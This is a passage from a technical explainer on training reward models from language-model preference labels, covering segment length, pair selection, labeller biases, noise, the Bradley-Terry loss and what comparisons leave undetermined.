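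When the judge gives only a yes-or-no answer, very long segments also make it hard to learn how much better one rollout is than the other. Suppose one rollout is better by 0.1 at every step, and the chance of preferring it is a logistic function of the total difference. Over 10 steps the chance is 73%, and doubling the advantage per step raises it to 88%, which noticeably changes the labels. Over 50 steps the chance is already 99.3%, so doubling the advantage hardly changes them. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a related effect for yes-or-no verdicts on individual segments. In simulated 24-step episodes, agents lost the least reward when the segments were equal in length, and generally lost more as the lengths became more uneven, particularly when one segment was very long.

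A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, needs extra time to process each frame. Luu and colleagues gave their model only the first, middle and last frame of each segment. A single frame gave too little information about the behaviour, and 30 frames made queries much slower. Even with three frames per segment, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours.

The maze study cut every rollout at 50 steps, so the reward model couldn't distinguish a mouse that would have reached the cheese at step 51 from one that never would have. If the labeller is given the full rollout and the reward model gets only the first 50 steps, some labels will depend on events missing from the reward model's input.

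A limit of 50 steps also doesn't make the rollouts equally long, because some mice reach the cheese sooner. A network that gives −0.1 for every step, whatever happens, would give −2 to a mouse that reaches the cheese in 20 steps and −5 to one that wanders for 50. It would then predict a 95% preference for the first mouse without having learned anything about cheese. Such a penalty might even explain some of the gains in the maze study, because it would lower the total reward for detours through the corner.

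Lee, Smith and colleagues avoided this shortcut by comparing only segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from the tasks, because the agent can already learn something about the goal from an episode that stops when a robot falls over.

### Turning rollouts into pairs

There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of *n* rollouts. The 158 rollouts in the maze study give 12,403 pairs, and the 1,000 training rollouts in Bleeding Edge give 499,500.

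These numbers overstate the evidence. If A is better than B and B is better than C, a consistent labeller must also prefer A to C, so the third comparison adds no information. A complete ranking of 158 rollouts determines all 12,403 comparisons but contains at most log₂(158!) bits of information, or about 930. Jelley and colleagues overlook this when they estimate the benefit of ranking five rollouts at once. They count the ten resulting comparisons as 2 bits per rollout, four times the 0.5 bits per rollout from comparing two. But five rollouts can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a ranking contains at most about 1.4 bits per rollout, a little under three times the figure for comparing two.

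Extra comparisons can still help with an inconsistent labeller because some of its errors average out, though errors caused by a particular rollout don't. In the maze study, each rollout appeared in about 23 of the 1,800 pairs on average, so if GPT-4 Turbo misread one path, the mistake could affect many labels. More pairs from the same rollouts also don't add new behaviour. The 158 rollouts had at most 50 steps each, so they contained no more than 7,900 steps in total, regardless of how the researchers paired them.

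Pairing rollouts that match on irrelevant features removes some misleading evidence. Because the maze study paired only rollouts from mazes of the same size, the reward model couldn't learn to predict the verdicts from maze size. This excluded about 85% of the possible pairs, but many of those would have been redundant. However, without pairs across sizes, the labels don't show how a good path in a small maze compares with a good path in a large one.

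The same approach could have helped in Bleeding Edge, because the starting point can't explain a preference between two runs that began at the same point. But matching would not have added successful runs from the right-hand side, and there were very few of those to compare.

### Choosing which pairs to query

The simplest approach is to pick pairs at random. Many of these will be easy, and the reward model may already predict the verdict correctly. A common alternative is to train several reward models on different samples of the labels and query the pairs on which they disagree. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the usual measure. If a fraction *p* of the models prefer the first rollout, their disagreement is

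$$p(1-p)$$

The disagreement measure is zero when all the models agree and highest when they are evenly split. Christiano and colleagues used three models, which can only agree or split two to one, so the measure sorted candidate pairs into only two groups. The researchers drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those with the most disagreement. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

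Later results are more favourable to choosing pairs the reward model is uncertain about. Lee, Smith and colleagues compared several selection methods on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs each and a program as the judge. Methods based on the reward model's uncertainty did best, while those that tried to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random choice. The uncertain pairs produced more ties, but the agents trained on them still earned more reward. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement in all its experiments because it most reliably led to the best policies. In *LEMUR*, choosing uncertain pairs helped consistently, but much less than using longer segments.

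Pairs that are hard for the reward model may also be hard for the labeller. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports that people made more mistakes as the difference in true reward between two segments shrank, and warns that choosing "informative" pairs can make this worse. A program that knows the true reward can recognise a near-tie, but a person or a language model may guess. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a similar problem with rollouts simulated by a planner that improves a set of candidate plans over several rounds. The researchers kept rollouts from every round because those from the last round alone could be too alike to label reliably.

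Information gain is a more careful measure, because it separates a lack of knowledge from a real near-tie. It is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of each model:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

*H* is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0 for a certain one. If two reward models both give the first rollout a 50% chance of being preferred, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, and the query is probably a waste. If one gives it 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50%, but each model's prediction is fairly certain. The gain is about 0.71 bits, because the verdict would show which model is wrong. Selecting by the entropy of the average prediction alone would rank the two pairs equally.

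### Saving the expensive labeller for hard pairs

Some of the pairs can go to a cheaper labeller than the main one, called the oracle, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, tested this with a system called ROVED on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door. Their cheaper labeller is an embedding model, which turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. It scores each frame by its similarity to a description of the task, adds up the scores over a 50-step segment, and labels the segment with the higher total as the better one.

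ROVED decides which pairs need the oracle by comparing the embedding model's label with the reward model's prediction. The mismatch is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the reward model gives that label. ROVED keeps the label if the mismatch is below a threshold that changes during training. If the mismatch is above about 6.9, which means *P* is less than one in a thousand, ROVED assumes the label is wrong and reverses it. Pairs between the two thresholds are candidates for the oracle.

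Training starts with 250 oracle labels. Every 3,000 steps after that, until the budget runs out, the system samples 128 new pairs and sends at most 32 uncertain ones to the oracle. It uses the oracle's labels to train the reward model and to adjust two small networks added to the embedding model. These networks also learn to infer which action the robot took between two consecutive frames, which helps them adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

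On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE's success rate with half as many oracle queries. It needed 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. The embedding model failed when used without an oracle. Gemini 1.5 Pro was tested as the oracle on fewer tasks because of the cost. On those tasks, ROVED with 10,000 queries did at least as well as an earlier method with 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query and the embedding model less than a hundredth of a second, so making 10,000 fewer Gemini queries saved roughly 14 hours.

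Ghosh and colleagues also took an embedding model adjusted for one task, such as opening a door, and reused it on a related task, such as opening a drawer. This reduced oracle queries on the second task by 75% to 90% compared with PEBBLE. Those figures are most relevant to a designer who needs both tasks, since the first task still requires labels.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from choosing the right pairs. In one test, the researchers sent random pairs to the oracle, and the agent did worse than with the full system, though it could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. But the test also dropped the step that filters out bad embedding labels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The embedding labels probably account for a good part of the benefit.

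The selection rule also misses some mistakes. If the embedding model and the reward model make the same mistake, such as favouring a gripper that hovers near the handle without pulling it, they agree and ROVED never sends the pair to the oracle. If the reward model is confidently wrong and the embedding model is right, ROVED reverses the correct label and strengthens the error. Also sending the oracle a few random pairs, including some the models agree on, would help reveal both kinds of mistake.

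## Asking a language model which rollout is better

After choosing a pair of rollouts, the designer must put them in a form the labeller can read, ask it which is better, and convert its reply into a preference label. Mistakes can occur at each step, and how much they harm the agent depends heavily on which pairs they affect.

### From recording to label

The shortest input to give the labeller is a summary of the rollout. Shen and colleagues wrote rules that reduced each rollout to a sentence or two stating whether the agent reached the gate, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. A labeller is unlikely to misread this, but it can judge only what the designer included. Nait El Barj and Sautory supplied the whole maze and path as numbers, so their labeller had to work out where the mouse went.

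Images suit tasks that are hard to put into words, such as folding a cloth. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues showed a vision-language model two images from the agent's experience and asked which was closer to the goal. In the robot-arm tasks, they made the arm transparent so the model would focus on the object. A simulator can also supply exact positions. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro received video frames and the simulator's record of the robot and objects, and its progress scores agreed well with human ones. Some queries also include an example of the task done properly. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), nearly all models estimated progress in human activities better when the example was given in pictures rather than text.

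The prompt also has to describe the task. Wang and colleagues used one template for all seven of their tasks and changed only the goal, which for one task was to minimise the distance between a cube and a hole. This wording gives the labeller a reason to prefer a failed attempt that left the cube closer to the hole, whereas "put the cube in the hole" could make all failures look equal.

Even rewording the task without changing its meaning can change a model's verdict. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had models score 2,390 robot recordings from 1 to 5, with about nine paraphrases of the task for each. They counted how often the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one paraphrase and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the end state, this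 happened to 16% of recordings with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 61% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Because a single stray score is enough for a recording to count, these rates are higher than those for individual paraphrases, which reversed the original verdict in about 5%, 10% and 26% of cases.

When a language model compares two rollouts using one prompt, any effect of the prompt's wording that raises both scores equally cancels out. Other effects may remain, and a designer who uses the same wording for every query will not notice them. Varying the wording between queries would expose some of these effects and average out others.

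Here is a short prompt for two rollouts in the same maze:

```
A mouse moves one square per step, for at most 20 steps.
Its goal is to reach the cheese, wherever it is, in as few
steps as possible.

Maze (S start, C cheese, # wall, . open):
. . C . .
. # . # .
. # . # .
. # . # .
S . . . .

Rollout 1: right 2, up 4. Ends after 6 steps.
Rollout 2: right 4, up 4, then stays put. Ends after 20 steps.

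First state where each mouse ends up and whether it reached
the cheese. Then compare the two rollouts.
On the last line, write only 1, 2 or TIE.
```

The first mouse reaches the cheese and the second goes to the empty corner, so a labeller that reads the paths correctly ends its reply with 1. The program stores this answer as the label (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the first rollout. It would store an answer of 2 as (0, 1) and TIE as (0.5, 0.5).

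The prompt asks for reasoning first because reasons written after the verdict can't affect it. Wang and colleagues first asked the model to describe and compare the images, then used a second query to turn that analysis into a label. When they asked for the label directly, the resulting agents did worse on three of four tasks. They used Gemini-Pro, a Google model from 2023, and more reasoning doesn't always help newer models. Jeung and colleagues found that explicit reasoning did not reliably make scores more consistent across paraphrases, and sometimes made them less consistent.

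The program then has to parse the reply. If the last line is anything other than 1, 2 or TIE, the program can ask again or discard the pair, but it shouldn't record a tie, because that would train the reward model to score the two rollouts equally. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at a time and discarded every reply that was not a valid ranking. Discarding can skew the data if failures are more common for some rollouts, such as long ones, so it helps to record which pairs were discarded. *TOPReward* (2026) avoids parsing when estimating a robot's progress by using the probabilities a model gives to possible next words instead of a number it writes. The same method would work for comparisons. If the model gave 60% to "1" and 40% to "2", the program could store the preference as (0.6, 0.4).

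Ties may not be worth keeping. Wang and colleagues dropped them, and Luu and colleagues compared keeping and dropping them on four robot-arm tasks where 3% to 36% of Gemini's verdicts were ties. Success rates were one to five percentage points higher without ties on all four tasks, though three of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. Luu and colleagues trained the policy directly on the preferences, so their result may not carry over to a reward model.

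### Asking in both orders

Labellers can favour a rollout because of where it appears in the prompt, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the maze study. To see what asking in both orders does about this, let *d* be how much better rollout A seems than rollout B, and let *b* be the labeller's pull towards whichever rollout comes second. If σ is the logistic function, the labeller picks A with probability σ(*d* − *b*) when A comes first and σ(*d* + *b*) when A comes second. The average is

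$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d-b)+\sigma(d+b)\big]$$

Suppose *b* is 1. If the rollouts are equally good, the labeller picks A 27% of the time in one order and 73% in the other, which averages to exactly 50%. If A is better by 2, the labeller picks it 73% and 95% of the time, which averages to 84%, a little below the 88% that an unbiased labeller would give.

Many labellers give nearly the same answer each time. If the labeller always picks the rollout with the higher total, its two verdicts agree when the magnitude of *d* is larger than *b* and contradict each other when it is smaller. Averaging then turns every pair closer than *b* into a tie. This removes the position preference, but it also removes any information the labeller could have given about those pairs. The stored labels are the same as those for pairs that really are equal.

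Asking only once, with the order chosen at random, takes less compute. The expected label is still the average over both orders, and the position preference acts as random noise, but the designer can no longer see which pairs would get contradictory verdicts. The worst choice is a fixed rule that orders the rollouts by one of their properties. If the program always puts the more recent rollout second, a preference for the second position becomes a preference for recent behaviour, and the reward model can learn it.

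Swapping the order of the rollouts doesn't correct errors caused by the rollouts themselves. If the labeller picks the same rollout in both orders, position didn't decide the choice, but the choice can still be wrong. Suppose A is worse than B by 1, but something irrelevant about A, such as a tidy path, adds 1.5 to its appeal. The labeller then favours A by 0.5. A position preference of 0.3 is too small to reverse this, so the labeller picks A in both orders and the pair gets a clear but wrong label.

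### Errors that follow the behaviour

One such error is a preference for longer descriptions, which in chatbot training rewards wordy answers. With rollouts, the length of the description often depends on what the agent did. If the prompt above listed every square, the successful mouse would have 7 entries and the other 21. A labeller biased towards detail would favour the slow mouse, and one biased towards brevity would favour the fast mouse for the wrong reason. To measure this bias, the designer can describe the same rollout twice, adding neutral detail to one version, and check how often the verdict isn't a tie. Grouping consecutive identical moves, as the example does, reduces the difference in length.

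Labellers also misread what happened. A program can work out from the recording where the agent went, so the designer can ask the labeller factual questions and count the wrong answers. The maze study tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could tell if a path reached the cheese, and it was right 77% of the time. More recent models still make such mistakes with images. In *TraversalBench* (2026), models had to follow a drawn path and list what it passed through. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the whole sequence correctly in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 78%, although they got 95% and 89% of the individual items right. Many failures were a single error in an otherwise correct list. In a maze, an error halfway along a path may not matter, but one at the end can make the labeller mistake a failed run for a successful one.

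Other visual tasks are much harder for these models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the questions, while people averaged 96.1%. The questions don't involve rollouts, but a labeller that can't count regions may struggle to tell which parts of a maze are connected. Models can also misjudge small movements. In one example from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a glass jug moved 2 cm to the right between two views. GPT-6 Astra got this exactly right and Claude Opus 5.5 was half a centimetre off, but Gemini 3.8 Flash reported no movement and Qwen 3.5 27B reported 7 cm to the left. One example can't give an error rate, but a movement this small can decide whether a robot has made progress.

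Finally, a labeller may judge how a rollout looks instead of what it achieved. Pairs where the two conflict, such as a clumsy success and a smooth failure, can test for this. Cutting a successful recording just before the end also works, because it changes the outcome but leaves the images almost the same. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) made training examples this way, and made others by keeping the recording whole and changing the instruction so that the robot's action no longer fulfilled it. It trained a judge with 4 billion parameters to score recordings from 1 to 5. The judge's average error was 0.85 points with both kinds of example, 1.08 without the shortened recordings, and 1.45 without either kind. Most existing robot recordings show successes, so training on them alone gives a judge few examples of failures that resemble success.

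A labeller shown only the last frame relies more on appearances, because it can't see how the scene came about. In *Robometer* (2026), on pairs that differed in quality, a model that compared whole videos improved accuracy by 27% over a general model prompted with the final frames. But the video model had also trained on robot comparisons, so the extra frames account for only part of the gain.

### Random errors and learned errors

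Suppose an ideal labeller prefers rollout A with probability *P*, and the real one reverses its verdict at random with probability *e*. The observed preference is then

$$e + (1-2e)P$$

Random reversals move the preference towards 50% but never past it, as long as the error rate *e* is below one half. The better rollout is therefore still preferred more often, and the errors average out with enough labels. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is about 1.6 times as many as with error-free labels at a 10% error rate, 6 times at 30% and 156 times at 46%.

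With a consistent bias, such as a liking for tidy paths, more labels only make the reward model's estimate of that bias more precise.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated walking and running robots on preferences from a program with access to the true reward, with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed. In some runs they reversed labels at random, and in others they targeted particular pairs, such as those with similar behaviour, very different forces at the joints, or almost equal scores from the reward model. Each result is the average of five runs.

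They used RIME, an algorithm for handling wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues based ROVED's filter on RIME, and both evaluate each label by how far it differs from the reward model's prediction. The table shows the final return for the simulated cheetah.

| Which labels Li and colleagues reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs with similar behaviour | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
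| Pairs with different joint forces | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs the reward model scored almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs with both similar behaviour and similar scores | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, the agent still learned something when the errors were random, but nothing when they were on pairs the reward model was unsure about. RIME is unlikely to catch these errors, because if the reward model gives each rollout a 50% chance of being preferred, the right and wrong labels differ equally from its prediction.

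With 10% errors, most of the score differences between targeted and random errors were smaller than the variation between runs, but the agent did worse with targeted errors in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and error type. The pattern was less consistent at higher error rates. With 30% errors, the two-legged walker scored 363 when the errors were random and 625 when they fell on pairs with different joint forces. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME recognised those errors more easily because they shared an obvious feature. RIME also had no reliable advantage over three algorithms without a filter. It was not the best of the four in 94% of the cheetah settings, 63% of the walker settings and 56% of the settings for a four-legged robot.

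The researchers then used three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as labellers. One task was CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, yet its agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained on labels with the same rate of random errors. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, while random errors also affect pairs that are easy to tell apart. If the model guessed on the nearly identical pairs and got all the others right, a 45.8% error rate would mean that it guessed on about 92% of pairs.

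The larger models do not fit this explanation. The middle-sized one got 7% of labels wrong and led to a return of −158, while random errors at the same rate led to −22. The largest got 0.8% wrong and also did somewhat worse than random errors at that rate. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so these differences may be due to chance. On a task where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the three models got 46%, 36% and 30% of labels wrong, and none of the agents learned the task. The goal sometimes hid most of the ball from view.

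The study therefore gives good evidence that where errors occur matters, but only weak evidence about where language models make them. Its targeted errors reversed the correct label regardless of which rollout that label favoured, so it didn't test the case that matters most for a learned reward, a labeller that consistently favours some irrelevant feature.

### How accurate the labellers are

Wang and colleagues found that their labeller was right more often than wrong on every task, and that its accuracy generally rose with how much the two images differed in progress. Agents trained on its labels did at least as well as agents trained on correct preferences in six of seven tasks. The exception was cloth folding, for which the researchers had already replaced Gemini-Pro with GPT-4V because Gemini-Pro did so poorly. Asking for preferences also worked better than asking for a score between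 0 and 1. In the drawer-opening task, most scores were 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

Luu and colleagues measured label accuracy and also trained agents on correct labels, which gives an idea of the cost of the errors.

| Task | Correct labels | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 66% | 84% |
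| Slide a plate | 81% | 59% | 57% |
| Open a door | 70% | 71% | 85% |

Gemini's labels were almost equally accurate for the drawer, the puck and the door, but their errors lowered the success rate by about 2, 18 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Each result comes from four runs that often differed by several points, so only the drop for the puck is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On average, agents succeeded 70% of the time with Gemini's labels, 78% with correct labels and 52% when they only imitated the recordings.

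The best measurements of newer models come from scoring single recordings, which is probably harder than comparing two. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot recordings that people had checked. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. The smaller GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and an 8-billion-parameter judge that the researchers trained did best, at 0.67. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 depending on the source of the recordings, so a model's average error is a poor guide to its error on a particular robot and camera.

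Jeung and colleagues used recordings from the same benchmark but balanced the scores more evenly. GPT-5.1 was off by just over 1 point on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by slightly less. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore not especially accurate, although it was among the most consistent of the general models across paraphrases.

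More accurate judges tend to produce better agents. In simulation, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the agent's eventual success. They compared versions of one model at different stages of training, which may have made similar kinds of errors. The correlation is therefore compatible with the results of Luu and colleagues, where equally accurate judges reduced the agent's performance by very different amounts on different tasks.

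Newer models have probably improved on these figures. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller, Katkuri and colleagues' best agents matched their oracle baseline at opening a drawer. But agents trained on Gemini's labels nearly did the same on a similar task in 2025, even though 30% of those labels were wrong, so we can't infer much about label accuracy from this result. A designer can get more relevant evidence by checking a few hundred of the model's verdicts on their own task, grouped by how different the rollouts are.

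### Judging without being able to do the task

One argument for using a language model as a labeller is that judging a rollout is easier than producing a good one. In the maze study, GPT-4 Turbo could usually tell whether a path reached the cheese but solved only 10% of mazes. Checking is easier because the labeller follows the path once, whereas finding a path may require trying many branches.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues provide further support by training a real robot arm with their 8-billion-parameter judge, which can only output scores and cannot move the arm. Success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, success reached 75% and 90%. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained specifically for reasoning about robots, was a less accurate judge and raised success to only 10% and 45%. Each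 figure comes from 20 attempts, so the rise from 5% to 10% is one extra success. In both tasks, the judge scored a finished attempt whose result was visible.

Judging is harder when the recording stops before the result. Suppose the cheese in the example maze is in the middle square and neither mouse has reached it. One mouse is halfway up the left-hand side, two squares from the cheese, but a wall is in between and the route takes six steps. The other is in the top right corner, with an open route of four steps. To prefer the second mouse, the labeller has to find both routes, which means solving the maze. A labeller that can't do this will probably choose the mouse that looks closer. It will make the same choice whichever mouse it is shown first, and the reward model will learn to reward mice for looking close to the cheese even when a wall makes their route longer.

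The same problem arises when an early mistake ruins the attempt later. An agent that drops its key where it can't get back to it has already failed, but a short clip may show only the agent walking towards the door. To spot the mistake, the labeller has to foresee that the agent will need the key, which takes much of the knowledge required to plan the task. Here it is enough to know from text that keys open doors, but that kind of knowledge is not enough in a puzzle where the decisive move has no familiar name.

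Neither the maze study nor *RoboReward* compared labellers that differed only in their skill at the task, which would test the claim directly. Designers can still make the labeller's job easier by letting each rollout finish before asking for a judgement, or by having the program calculate the facts that take skill to work out. In the maze, a few lines of code can calculate the true distance to the cheese, but the designer could then use that distance as a reward without asking a language model.

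## Fitting the reward model, and what comparisons leave undetermined

A preference label compares two whole rollouts, but PPO works best with a reward at every step. To get per-step rewards from these labels, the designer assumes a rule for how the labeller chooses between rollouts and uses that rule to fit the reward model.

### From labels to a loss

The reward model gives each step a number, and a rollout's total S is the sum of its numbers. Suppose each rollout also has a positive strength *w*, and the labeller picks the first rollout with probability *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂). A total can be negative but a strength can't, so the Bradley-Terry model sets *w* = e^S. Dividing top and bottom by the first rollout's strength leaves a logistic function of the difference between the totals:

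$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_1-S_2)}},\qquad S_i=\sum_t \hat r_{i,t}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. In the reward model, each extra point of difference in reward multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring rollout is preferred by about 2.7.

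Training adjusts the network to make the labels as probable as possible. If a label puts weight μ₁ on the first rollout and μ₂ on the second, the cross-entropy loss for the pair is

$$L=-\mu_1\ln P(1 \succ 2)-\mu_2\ln P(2 \succ 1)$$

If the reward model gives two rollouts total rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first and 1.31 if they preferred the second. A tie gives each outcome a weight of one half, so its loss is the average, 0.81. This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two totals are equal. Training on a tie therefore pulls the totals together, whereas dropping the pair has no effect on them. Christiano and colleagues kept ties but dropped pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

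The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in totals is P − μ₁. In the example, that is −0.27 if the first rollout won, 0.23 for a tie and 0.73 if the second won, so a surprising label changes the network more than an expected one. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, argue that this makes the method fragile when labels are wrong. If the totals differ by *d*, the slope for a wrong label is e^*d* times as large in size as for a right one, which is 2.7 times at a difference of 1 and 148 times at a difference of 5. The slope for a wrong label never exceeds 1 in size, however, and the ratio grows because the slope for a right label shrinks towards zero as the prediction becomes confident.

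A designer can limit the damage from wrong labels by assuming that the labeller answers at random a fixed share of the time. If that share is 10%, the predicted probability changes from P to 0.05 + 0.9P. When the two rewards differ by 5, this reduces the size of a wrong label's loss gradient with respect to that difference from 0.99 to 0.11.

### How single steps get credit

Because the total is a plain sum, a label changes every step reward in a rollout by the same amount. Differences between steps come from the overlap between rollouts. Suppose two mice run up the same corridor, then one turns towards the cheese and the other towards an empty corner, and the labeller prefers the first. The update raises the reward for every step of the first rollout and lowers it for every step of the second. The corridor steps are in both rollouts, so their changes cancel, leaving a higher reward on the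 way to the cheese and a lower one on the way to the corner. But if every successful rollout uses a corridor that no failed rollout enters, the changes to the corridor steps don't cancel, and those steps get credit too.

Many different step rewards can fit the same labels. For example, a four-step rollout that ends at the cheese and has a total reward of 1.2 could have step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.2, or 0.3 each, or 1.2, 0, 0 and 0. If the label ranks this rollout above one with a total of 0.2, the loss is 0.31 in all three cases. But the three are very different for the agent, a mouse. With the third, it collects the full 1.2 on its first move, whether or not it goes on to find the cheese.

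Comparing this rollout with one that starts with the same move but never reaches the cheese could rule this out. If the first move earned everything, both totals would be 1.2, and the model would wrongly predict a 50% chance of either being preferred. Without such a comparison, which of the three the network learns depends on its design and starting weights.

Some designers don't divide the total. The reward model of Jelley and colleagues reduces each of up to 100 frames to three numbers, joins these and computes one score for the whole run. They used this score as the return for every action in the run. This worked for runs of about ten seconds, but in a long episode it is hard to tell from a single score which actions contributed to it. Comparing single images also avoids dividing a total, since each side of a comparison then has only one reward.

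### What unlimited labels would leave open

More data removes only some of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons. It considers a noisy labeller that follows the Bradley-Terry model and a noise-free labeller that always prefers the higher return.

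| What the labeller compares | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Stretches of any length, with noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole rollouts from the start, with noise | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Stretches of any length, without noise | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale and, in some environments, more than the scale |
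| Whole rollouts from the start, without noise | Everything that remains with noise, the scale and possibly more |

Potential-based shaping gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When we add up the discounted rewards along a rollout, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The last term is zero if the episode ends, because the definition requires a potential of zero there, and discounting shrinks it toward zero if the episode goes on forever. If every starting state has the same potential *k*, every return therefore changes by −*k*, and we cannot detect the change by comparing whole rollouts.

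Shaping also leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless if the agent finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often don't find one. How the reward is divided between steps can then affect how fast the agent learns and which suboptimal policy it gets stuck on.

Comparing stretches of any length reveals more about the reward because it includes comparing a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero. If the labeller prefers the step 73% of the time, the step's reward must be 1. Nobody asks a language model whether one step is better than nothing, so the first row of the table describes an idealized case. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on stretch length to future work.

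A common restriction is to compare only segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every step's reward then raises both totals by the same amount and changes no prediction. With unequal lengths, the constant can reverse the predicted preference. Suppose the rollout with a total of 1.2 has 4 steps and the one with a total of 0.2 has 10. Adding 0.5 per step makes the totals 3.2 and 5.2, and the predicted probability of preferring the first rollout drops from 0.73 to 0.12.

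This fits the result about shaping. If episodes never end, giving every state the same potential adds the same constant to every step, so the labels can't determine the constant. If episodes can end at different times, the potential has to be zero when an episode ends, and the constant no longer counts as shaping. Adding the constant can then change what the agent does, for instance by making it worthwhile to prolong an episode.

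### Why the scale depends on noise

Skalse and colleagues represent the labeller's consistency with a number β that multiplies every return. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same predictions, so the labels determine only the product of β and the rewards. The formula at the start of this section sets β to 1, which means the labeller picks the better of two rollouts 73% of the time when their returns differ by one point.

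If the labels are perfectly consistent, no finite difference in reward fits them best. The loss for a correctly predicted pair falls from 0.31 at a difference of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, but never reaches zero. The rewards therefore keep growing as training continues, though more and more slowly. Their scale then depends on when the designer stops training or how strongly the designer penalises large outputs. The scale matters when the learned reward has to be combined with an environment reward that has its own scale.

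Noisy labels can thus be more informative than noise-free ones, because the frequency of each choice shows how large a difference is, while noise-free labels show only the order. Suppose a labeller always prefers reaching the cheese to stopping near it, and stopping near it to getting lost. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 10, 9 and 0. But if the mouse has to choose between stopping near the cheese and a risky route that reaches the cheese half the time and otherwise gets it lost, the risky route is better under the first set of scores and stopping is better under the second. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that noise-free comparisons aren't enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are partly random.

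A language model that gives nearly the same answer every time is close to the noise-free case, even if many of its answers are wrong. Asking about each pair in both orders restores a little of the missing information. Suppose rollout A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C. When the model compares A with B or B with C, its choice depends on which rollout comes first, so both pairs get fifty-fifty labels, but it prefers A to C in both orders. The loss is lowest when the total rewards of neighbouring rollouts are about 0.76 apart, which gives a 68% chance of preferring A to B or B to C, and an 82% chance of preferring A to C. The fit therefore recovers the order within the close pairs, even though the labels for those pairs don't indicate it. The two ties also stop the reward scale from growing without limit.

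### Rewards for places the agent never went

The unreachable steps in the table matter most for goal misgeneralisation. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, even infinitely many comparisons from those mazes can't determine the reward for standing in an empty corner.

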